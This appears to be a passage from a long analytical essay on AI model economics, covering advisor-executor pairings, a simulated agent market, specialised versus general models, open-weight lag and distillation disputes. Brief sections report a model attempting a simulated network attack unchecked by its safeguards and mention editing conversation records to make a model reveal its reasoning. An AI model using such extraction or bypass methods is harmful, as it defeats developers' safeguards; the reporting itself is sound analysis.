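If the large model becomes cheap enough, *K* falls towards 1 + *qk* and the pair loses its advantage. With *q* = 0.10 and *k* = 5, this happens once the large model can do the whole job for 1.5 times the price of the small one. List prices are much further apart than that (in August, Lehrburger listed Fable 5 at ten times the price of Haiku 4.5 per token), but customers pay for finished work, and a more capable model often needs fewer steps and less thinking. For this reason, Anthropic now advises customers to start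 with its most intelligent generally available model and turn the effort down. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, Martin found that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper caching, but at the old prices Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40 per cent less.

Prices for large models are also falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of 8 dollars per million tokens read and 40 dollars per million written, a fifth less than Fable 5.1's.

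The arrangement also fails when the small model cannot detect that it is stuck. The customer could make it consult the advisor on every task, which sets *q* to 1 and raises the average cost per task to 1 + *k*. If a consultation costs nearly as much as having the large model do the task, the small model is an added expense. If the customer instead lets the small model continue without advice, *d* rises.

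Expensive mistakes can outweigh the saving even when everything else works. On BrowseComp, the Haiku pair was a better choice than Sonnet only if a mistake cost less than five Sonnet runs. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable alone cost about 80 cents more per task than the pair and solved eight more tasks in every hundred, so the pair is the better choice only if an unsolved task costs less than about 10 dollars. Half an hour of a programmer's time to fix the fault will usually cost more than that. Two tiers make most sense where mistakes cost little or are easy to catch, as with a wrong billing code that the insurer's computer will reject.

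A small model can also become good enough to need no advice, which removes the need for two tiers. Martin describes a customer-support system that ran on Opus 4.8 until an automated search switched it to Sonnet 5 at low effort and corrected its instructions. On 14 test cases not used in the search, the new system scored 90.5 per cent against the original's 78.6, at about a fifth of the cost. It did so without consulting a larger model, though 14 cases are too few to establish much.

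Anthropic accepts an advisor only if it ranks at least as high as the executor. *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* now allows Haiku 5.5 to advise Opus 4.6, which was the advisor when the tool went on sale in April. Within eight months, then, the company's cheapest class of model had reached at least the level of the advisor that customers were paying extra to consult.

So no particular pairing is likely to last. The two-tier pattern can last as long as each new large model solves valuable problems that the new small ones cannot, and costs so much more to run that people hesitate to use it for everything. Those conditions held on SWE-bench Pro in the summer of 2026, but not for Lehrburger's insurance claims, where a mid-sized model was enough.

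### One owner for both tiers

In Anthropic's version, the same company owns the executor, the advisor and the server that connects them. Anthropic sets the prices of both models, so it can widen or close the price gap that makes using two models worthwhile. It also decides which customers can use which models. Its least restricted top model, Mythos, is open only to approved organisations, while other customers get the same underlying model with extra safeguards, as Fable. Models from one developer may also share blind spots, in which case the advisor will miss some of the executor's errors.

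The two models don't have to come from the same company. OpenRouter launched its own advisor tool in June, and according to its documentation, developers can use Anthropic's format with any company's executor. LiteLLM is software that connects different suppliers' models, and its manual, *Advisor Tool*, includes an example in which an OpenAI model consults Claude. Krohn cites OpenRouter's figure that a frontier advisor costs 67 times as much per token as a budget model, a far wider gap than the one within Anthropic's range.

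Anthropic has a reason to prefer selling both models. On the SWE-bench Pro figures, it receives all of the $1.40 when a customer uses Sonnet with Fable. If the customer replaced Sonnet with an open-weight model, Anthropic would receive only about 65 cents for the advice, and less as the executor improved. The owner of a large model has less reason to worry about how customers divide their work among models if it owns all of them.

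Anthropic has also made the advice harder to copy. When the newest Opus model acts as advisor, Anthropic encrypts the replies, so the server can pass them to the executor but the customer cannot read them. A hospital therefore cannot train a small model of its own on this advice. The restriction is narrow, since customers can still read the advice of the older Opus 4.8 or put their questions to the newest Opus directly.

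Customers may have more to gain by owning the advisor. *Advisor Strategy in Agents* (Chawla, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reversed the roles by training a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write advice for an unmodified GPT-5. GPT-5's score on a tax-filing test rose from 31.2 to 53.6 per cent. The small model only had to learn what GPT-5 tended to get wrong on that kind of task, and did not need to be the more intelligent of the two. A firm could own such a specialist, keep its training data private and rent the generalist.

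## A test market in which specialists competed with a generalist

A firm has little reason to own a specialist if a generalist will soon do the same job better. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, let the two compete in a small artificial market. They gave AI agents money, made them bid for work and removed those that went broke. When they added a generalist that could use every tool, it did not take over the market.

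The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate people who each know only a small part of what an economy needs. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a program on this principle, in which simple rules paid one another for the right to act. Qi and colleagues replaced Baum's rules with language models.

### How the agents earn and lose money

Each agent has a condition for waking up, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and some money. A question about a company's accounts might wake one agent that searches official filings and another that searches the web. The higher bidder acts, and pays its bid to whichever agent acted before it, or to the house if it is the first. Its work may then wake other agents, which bid in turn. The agent that acts last collects the reward for a good result. If an agent bids *b*, earns a reward *r* (usually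 zero until the end) and the next winner bids *b*′, its profit is

*r* + *b*′ − *b*.

Suppose a searching agent bids 2, a reading agent bids 3, an answering agent bids 5, and a correct answer earns 10. The searcher makes a profit of 1, the reader 2 and the answerer 5. If the answer is wrong, the answerer loses 5 and the others keep their profits. But after enough losses the answerer goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the reader. Each agent's income therefore depends on its work being useful to the next.

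Agents also pay rent, so an idle one eventually runs out of money. The program deletes bankrupt agents and has the language model write new ones, either by varying the richest agent's instructions or by correcting those of an agent that failed. The first time a new agent could act, the program permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid, so it gets at least one trial. Agents that bid more than their work is worth lose money and are deleted, while profitable agents give rise to variants that outbid them.

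Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up close to the value of the best available agent's work. The proof assumes that payoffs stay the same and that there is always a chance that a nearly ideal newcomer will appear. The first assumption fits the AI industry poorly, because a major new model can suddenly change what a specialist's work is worth. Bankruptcy also doesn't always break up a cartel, because agents that pass money among themselves can survive if the group as a whole covers its costs. They could even form a monopoly.

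### Scores on five tasks

Qi and colleagues restricted most of the agents so that none could easily do a whole task alone. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. In financial research, each specialist had one of four tools. The researchers ran the market on practice tasks, then froze the agents and tested them on new tasks.

| Task | Language model | Market of agents | Comparison |
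|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, per cent correct | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 | 51.9, single agent |
| Competition mathematics, per cent correct | Gemma-2-9B | 45.1 | 44.3, single agent |
| Financial research, per cent correct | Not named | 60.0 | 45.0, single agent; 50.0, agents that debate; 50.0, self-improving agents |
| Scientific research, per cent correct | Gemini-3-Flash | 8.5 on average, 20.0 at best | 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best, self-improving agents |
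| Chip design, energy multiplied by delay (lower is better) | Gemma-4-31B | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, specialised software |
| Moving data between clouds, cost (lower is better) | GPT-5-mini | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930, a coding agent that evolves programs |

The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. The 57.0 per cent for Llama is from the best run, and the same set-up averaged 43.9 per cent, well below the single agent's 51.9. The finance test had only 20 questions, and the market beat its closest rivals by two.

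The auction may also contribute less to the results than the rewriting of instructions. On the finance test, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent. It averaged 48.0 per cent without the auction and 26.0 per cent without the rewriting step, which corrects failed agents.

### Why the generalist did not take over

In one test, Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent with all four finance tools, for searching company filings, searching the web, reading web pages and retrieving stored documents. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth of the 30 training tasks, then dropped back to a single agent. The filing and web-search specialists kept growing in number, to roughly five to eight agents late in training.

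Qi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the instructions. The filing specialist learned to check that it had the right company, type of document and financial year, and not to confuse a division's figures with the company's total. The generalist learned a long list of sensible precautions, such as splitting up the question, covering every year and cross-checking sources. These made it more careful overall but not especially good at any one step, so specialists outbid it on the steps they specialised in.

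This is a plausible account of how instructions work, but it has little bearing on separately trained models, because every agent in the market runs on the same model, whose weights never change. The agents differ only in their instructions and tools, so the generalist has no more underlying ability than the specialists. In the AI industry, a generalist is often a larger model trained on far more data, while a specialist may have its own weights and cost much less to run. The experiment leaves out these differences in ability and running costs; its agents pay bids and rent but nothing for computing.

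A developer could also remove the generalist's disadvantage fairly easily, by storing the specialists' instructions in a library and having the generalist load the relevant ones for each step. The market would then contain a single agent that uses the same instructions as the specialists did.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of market share, because one agent can win many auctions. Qi and colleagues report that specialists won often, but not how often. The generalist was still in the market at the end, so the experiment is better evidence that specialists and a generalist can coexist than that specialists outcompete it.

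In the scientific research task, some specialists even became more general. Early in training, one successful answer took ten steps and five kinds of agent, with verifiers repeatedly checking the executor's work. The executor's descendants gradually learned to do those checks themselves. Later, with 14 agents available, an answer to a question on protein purification took only three steps and received full marks. The executor's descendants were mainly responsible for nine of the eleven successful runs. Another later question still took ten steps and all five kinds of agent, so the other roles remained useful, but the executor's descendants had taken over much of their work.

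One company could own all the agents, however many there are, and the model they run on. The experiment is therefore evidence for dividing work among roles, but it does not show how many models there will be or who will own them.

### The case for small models with their own weights

The test market did not include the kind of specialist that NVIDIA researchers defend in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They argue that such models are already good enough for most of what agents do. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and coding while running about 15 times faster. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o at calling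 software tools. Other comparisons are less favourable than they sound. For example, the 70-billion-parameter models that one family of small models matched were two years old.

The researchers also think small models suit the work better. An agent's software usually asks for the same few things in a fixed format, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. A hospital's billing program that requires a code cannot use a paragraph, even a helpful one. Training a small model on one format makes formatting mistakes rarer and takes a few hours on graphics processors, so a developer can correct a fault overnight.

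Once a developer has recorded an agent's requests and sorted them into recurring tasks, the next step the researchers recommend is to choose a small model for each task, based on the model's ability, licence and memory needs, and train it. As the work changes, the developer collects new examples and retrains both the small models and the router that chooses between them. The large model handles the remaining requests.

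That remainder may be substantial. The researchers examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle about 60 per cent of the requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 per cent in Open Operator, which automates office tasks, and 70 per cent in Cradle, which operates computer programs by looking at the screen. These figures are judgements about the agents' designs, not measurements.

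Even if the estimates are right, large models would still use most of the compute. Let *s* be the share of requests that move to a small model, and let the small model cost a fraction *c* of what the large one costs per request. The large model's share of the remaining compute is

(1 − *s*)/(1 − *s* + *sc*).

For MetaGPT, with *s* = 0.6 and a small model that uses a twentieth of the compute per request, the large model's share of compute is 0.40/0.43, or 93 per cent, even though total compute falls by 57 per cent. The calculation assumes requests of equal length. If the hard ones are longer, the large model's share is higher.

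### A tuned model that beat the largest ones

Chess is the best-known case of a small system beating a large one. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an O'Reilly article, Rosenblat (2026) contrasts chatbots that make illegal moves with Stockfish, a chess program that runs on a home computer and is much stronger than any human player. But Stockfish is a search program, so its success is weak evidence about small language models, and a large model could use it as a tool. Rosenblat's other examples are more relevant. In one, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model that did better than the GPT-5 series in a few negotiations, such as bargaining over a salary.

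The hedge fund Bridgewater provides a fuller test. Its investors must decide which of the many documents they receive deserve attention. Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, turned this work into six tasks, such as judging whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates. Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested* reports that frontier models scored below 50 per cent when told only what the task was. Bridgewater's experts then wrote careful instructions and reframed some questions, which raised the best model's score to 78.2 per cent. Automated attempts to improve the instructions did not raise it further.

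Bridgewater next tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that had scored 44.8 per cent. Expert labels are expensive, so the team started with labels from non-experts. According to Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the team trained a model on these labels and then had it answer the same examples. Where its answer differed from the label, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, and the team sent only those examples to the experts.

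The tuned model scored 84.7 per cent on examples held back from training, above the 80 per cent that investors wanted before they would rely on such a system. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that it made 29.8 per cent fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5, the best frontier model, and cost 13.8 times less per task. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that these figures come from the companies' own evaluation.

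Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, more than 20 times NVIDIA's limit for a small model, so its win is evidence for specialised models but only weak evidence for small ones. GPT 5.5 also had good instructions but no training on Bridgewater's examples, and a frontier model tuned on them might have done better still. The result does show that experts could not put everything they knew into written instructions, and that a model could learn some of the rest from their decisions.

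### When general models overtake specialised ones

Specialists have often lost such a lead. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on general text and its own archive of financial documents. Within months GPT-4, a general model, had beaten it on several standard financial tests. John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor (2026), in a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, observe that specialised models said to match the most advanced models have often matched only the previous generation.

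Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* reports that by mid-2025 general models were beating the tuned legal model built by Harvey, a legal AI company, on Harvey's own test. Harvey scrapped the model and built a service that sends each legal task to whichever outside model suits it. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* lists the winners as models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Four competing companies had passed the specialist at about the same time, so its defeat reduced the variety of models without giving one company control.

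In 2026 specialists became attractive to Harvey again. Its partner Fireworks AI tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on Harvey's benchmark of long legal tasks. In Fireworks AI's *Open Source Agents Frontier Advisors*, the tuned model completed 15 tasks out of 100 for $84, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The cost per completed task was $5.60 for the tuned model and about $68 for Opus. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor add that Anthropic released a new Opus model a few days before these results came out, and it retook the lead, although the tuned model was still cheaper.

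By August, Harvey had a new specialist, Tenet, which started from the larger Kimi K3. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3. Any one specialist may last only a few months. Harvey's lasting asset seems to be its collection of legal tasks and its way of marking them, which it can use to tune each new generation of models.

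General models are taking over more completely in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of its general Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard. The broad range of new results OpenAI presented in October 2026 also came from an internal model, without a separate system for each branch of mathematics.

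*Economy of Minds* contains another example, from chip design, where lower scores are better. Purpose-built software scored 80.2, a single general agent 43.1 and the market of agents 39.3. Switching to a general language model produced about nine-tenths of the improvement, and dividing the work produced only the last tenth.

### Two replies from the defenders of many models

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect specialists to win anyway. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A system that spends a fixed budget of energy and computing on one task should beat one that spreads the same budget over many. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at each of them if the tasks compete for its capacity. Their example of a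 strong specialist is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins.

The theorem is weaker evidence here than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern, whereas law, finance and medicine share language, arithmetic and a good deal of reasoning. They accept that learning related tasks together can help. The generalist also has a larger budget, so a specialist wins only if focus is worth more than that budget and everything the generalist learns from related work. This was true of protein folding in 2021 but apparently not of Harvey's first legal model.

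Goldfeder and colleagues have a better answer to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit more computing tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a subject. They agree with Sutton, but say that a developer can build less knowledge about proteins into a system and still gain by training it only on proteins. Bridgewater's result fits this. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general model could match a specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself.

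*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) focuses more on discovery than on efficiency. It argues that groups whose members think differently search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and can include both cautious and daring members. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, while a few dissenters kept working on the correct theory that bacteria caused them. One model, or many copies of it, might have settled on acid and stopped looking for other causes.

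By this standard the agents in *Economy of Minds* offer limited variety. Singer and Garzino Demo think different instructions help, because a model told to reason like an economist will notice different things from one told to reason like a political theorist. But if the model's training data has a gap, every character it plays will probably share that gap. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different training data or designs to make much less similar mistakes.

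This is a good reason for a research laboratory to consult several separately built models, but a weak reason for a hospital to buy several billing systems. It also does not ensure that anyone will build such a range of models. A customer who picks the highest-scoring model benefits at once, while the harm from everybody making the same choice appears later and affects everyone. Singer and Garzino Demo would reward models for departing from the consensus, but somebody has to pay for the rewards, and a single company could run all the varied models.

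### Where specialists survive

Whether a specialist is worth building depends largely on how long it has to repay its cost. Let *F* be the cost of collecting examples and training the model, *n* the number of tasks a month, *v* the saving on each task after allowing for mistakes, and *t* the number of months before a general model does the job as well for as little money. The specialist pays for itself if

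*n* × *t* × *v* > *F*.

On the Fireworks figures, the tuned model saved about $8.70 per attempted task. If it cost $100,000 to build (an invented figure), it would break even after about 11,500 tasks. A large firm with 1,000 such tasks a month would reach that number in just under a year. A small firm with 50 a month would take 19 years, so it should rent a general model.

High volume is therefore the first requirement. It also helps if the task stays the same, because changing it requires new examples and more training. Private data can lengthen *t*. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think Bridgewater's lead may last longer than most because outside models cannot learn its investors' unpublished judgements, though they note that AI companies are hiring experts to supply similar knowledge.

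*F* and the cost of mistakes are lower when a model's output is cheap to check. Database queries are cheap to check because a developer can run each one and see whether it returns the right result, without paying an expert to mark it. Bridgewater (2026) found that a tuned Kimi K2.6 beat both GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on such queries.

Hospital billing codes meet all these conditions fairly well. Rare diagnoses meet almost none of them, because the cases are few and varied, and a mistake may stay hidden for months. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* also leaves complex repairs across large codebases to large models.

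The specialists that survive may still have much in common. Rosenblat describes LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A hosting company can keep one base model running and add a different set for each customer, so a hospital's prescription checker no longer needs its own hardware, which would sit idle at night. This removes much of the cost problem that NVIDIA's researchers conceded, but thousands of specialists could then share one base model and its blind spots.

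Most of the specialists at Bridgewater and Harvey began as Chinese open-weight generalists, either Qwen or Kimi. According to Rosenblat, many companies that build leading models have stopped letting customers tune them, so a firm that wants its own specialist increasingly needs open weights. If developers stopped releasing open weights, the existing specialists would still work, but their owners would have no better base to move to, and general models would probably overtake the specialists within a few generations.

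## Open-weight models and how long a lead lasts

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the open-weight model on which Harvey built Tenet. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, but uses only 16 of its 896 expert networks for any one token. Moonshot AI concedes in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the scores are close. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 counts 35 benchmarks in the post. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

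Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and three of them are its own. Two-thirds of them test vision or work done by agents. None covers hacking, biology or very long documents, and they include little serious mathematics. On several coding tests, Moonshot also ran K3 in its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools). This seems to have made little difference, at least on the coding test DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in the standard one.

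Outside testers confirmed some of this. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading US model in blind comparisons of web-page code. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* notes that K3 invented facts more often than its predecessor. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

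K3 did worst at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran together. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best US models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

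The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This makes sense, because US companies' public models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a rival fewer good answers to copy. The two institutes had switched those safeguards off in the US models they tested.

### Measuring the lag

There are two ways to measure how far an open-weight model such as K3 trails the leading models. The lag is the number of months since the leaders were at its present level, and the gap is the difference in ability today. The research group Epoch AI measures both on a general index. It estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026) found that from January to May the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones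 by four months on average, or 8 points on the index.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after K2.6, scored 159.4. K2.6 therefore lagged by at least five months and nearly 8 points. Epoch's error range for K2.6, 148 to 159, covers most of the gap in scores, so the average over several models is more reliable than the figure for any one.

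UK AISI measured hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a February model on the short tasks and a model from the previous November on the main simulated network. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results.

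A separate independent comparison uses 17 benchmarks. For each score on a benchmark, it measures the time from when the first closed model reaches that score to when the first open-weight model does. Nine of the benchmarks have public questions, and the other eight keep at least some of theirs private.

| Published | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index, Epoch AI | 3 months |
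| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, CAISI | 8 months |
| May 2026 | General index, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking, UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's general index, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
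| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Training probably explains part of the difference between public and private benchmarks. A developer can train on public questions, sometimes by accident because they appear across the web, or on practice tasks that closely resemble them. Private questions are harder to prepare for. But the private figure may also be a little too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host's faulty set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

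Everyday work may be closer to the private figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They say this is partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model, and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide.

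The estimated gap depends just as much on the choice of index. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but around five months behind on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis gives more than half of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 does best.

The measurements also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that it fell from between six and ten months in 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open-weight developers matched the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents. Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and matching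 the first model of an era is easier than matching the latest. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

All these figures also measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. On scaling01's projection, Moonshot will match Mythos Preview's general score around 23 December, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model. The trend for Chinese models as a whole puts the match in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

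A reasonable summary is that open-weight models trail the best models on sale by four to seven months, and by longer in mathematics and on unfamiliar problems. This doesn't count models that the leading developers have not released.

### How capability spreads

Followers can stay this close partly because a leader cannot hide that a new method works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finds a new method, trains an impressive model and sells it, and the others then work out what it did. For example, before OpenAI released o1, a published paper on rewarding each step of a solution and OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown had both pointed towards models that reason at length. By the middle of 2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on the subject. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview.

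Brown's move gave outsiders a clue, but researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them. In 2023 a group left Meta's AI laboratory to start the French company Mistral, whose Mixtral was among the strongest open-weight models by December. Export controls and passwords don't stop this kind of transfer, though a contract may slow it.

Much of the knowledge is public anyway. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot published K3's weights along with a technical report, code that speeds up its calculations on graphics processors, and tools for running many agents. Moonshot says its new design gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as its previous one. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI can use the design too. Published methods help anyone with the computers to use them, especially those with the most.

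Cheaper hardware spreads the use of models more than the making of them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. But K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, even at roughly four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which few hospitals have. A hospital would more likely rent K3 from a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, which processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Since several hosts can run the same weights, the hospital could still change supplier without changing its model.

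All this depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. Alibaba already sells access to some of its larger Qwen models without releasing the weights. Moonshot charges much more for K3 than for its predecessor, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that K3's weights come with a custom licence. A joint report from the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) calls open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the companies have begun to profit from it. Whatever the motive, a company that has caught up has less to gain from free releases than one still trying to win customers. The spread of open weights may therefore slow just as the followers catch up with the leaders.

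### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives followers a more direct way to catch up, because they can train their own models on the answers a leader sells. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude. Around the same time, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access limits.

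In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide where a request comes from, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States.

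Both sides have a point about distillation, but neither has measured how much it helps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not quantify its role in Chinese AI. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion copied tokens would equal only about half of one per cent of that total. Copied answers therefore cannot be the source of most of these models' general knowledge.

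Exchanges with a stronger model could matter much more late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools. NVIDIA's researchers used at most 100,000 examples per task, and at that limit 16 million exchanges would cover at least 160 tasks. A follower can also use a stronger model to grade the answers of the model it is training, which takes few tokens and leaves little trace in the finished product.

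On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than the US ones since about autumn 2025. Distillation would explain this, but so would the ordinary advantage of following laboratories that have already worked out the methods. The comparison features the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which makes the catch-up look faster than it is for the rest.

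Anthropic tightened its defences against copying in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company now restricts customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that can get a model to reveal its reasoning, and separates its older models more strictly from its newer ones. These measures make copying through Anthropic's own service more expensive. But *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with the model, which is much harder to stop. The House committee found that US firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models.

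The US government has mostly issued warnings and proposals. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have the national standards agency advise companies on defences. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House committee's report, published five days later, recommends penalties for illicit copying and more sharing of information about it. It also recommends building a competitive American open-weight model, which would spread capability further, but from an American supplier.

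It is too early to know whether any of this has lengthened the lag. A leader can make distillation slow and expensive, but can prevent it only by not selling its model's answers. The more the owner of a large model wants to protect its lead, the more reason it has to keep the model for itself, which could end the division of labour between small and large models.

### A model in which the leader's advantage peaks

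Suppose that the leaders did stop all copying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that their advantage would still shrink in the end, because each further increase in compute improves a model less than the one before. They start from a standard formula:

*L* = *AC*^(−*α*) + *L*₀.

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *C* is the compute used in training, and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper's value for *α* is 0.155, so ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 30 per cent.

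A leader and a follower each begin with $1,000 to spend on training. Every year, better hardware gives both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower spends $1,000 every year, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92-fold, a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year as it did the year before, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

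If *C*₀ is the compute that each begins with, the leader's advantage after *t* years is

*AC*₀^(−*α*) × (3.92^(−*αt*) − 14^(−*αt*)).

At first the leader's loss falls faster, and the advantage grows. But the leader soon has little removable loss left, while the follower still has plenty, so eventually the follower's loss falls faster. The advantage peaks when the two are falling at the same rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

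*t* = ln(ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ)/ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ))/(*α* ln *g*ᵢ),

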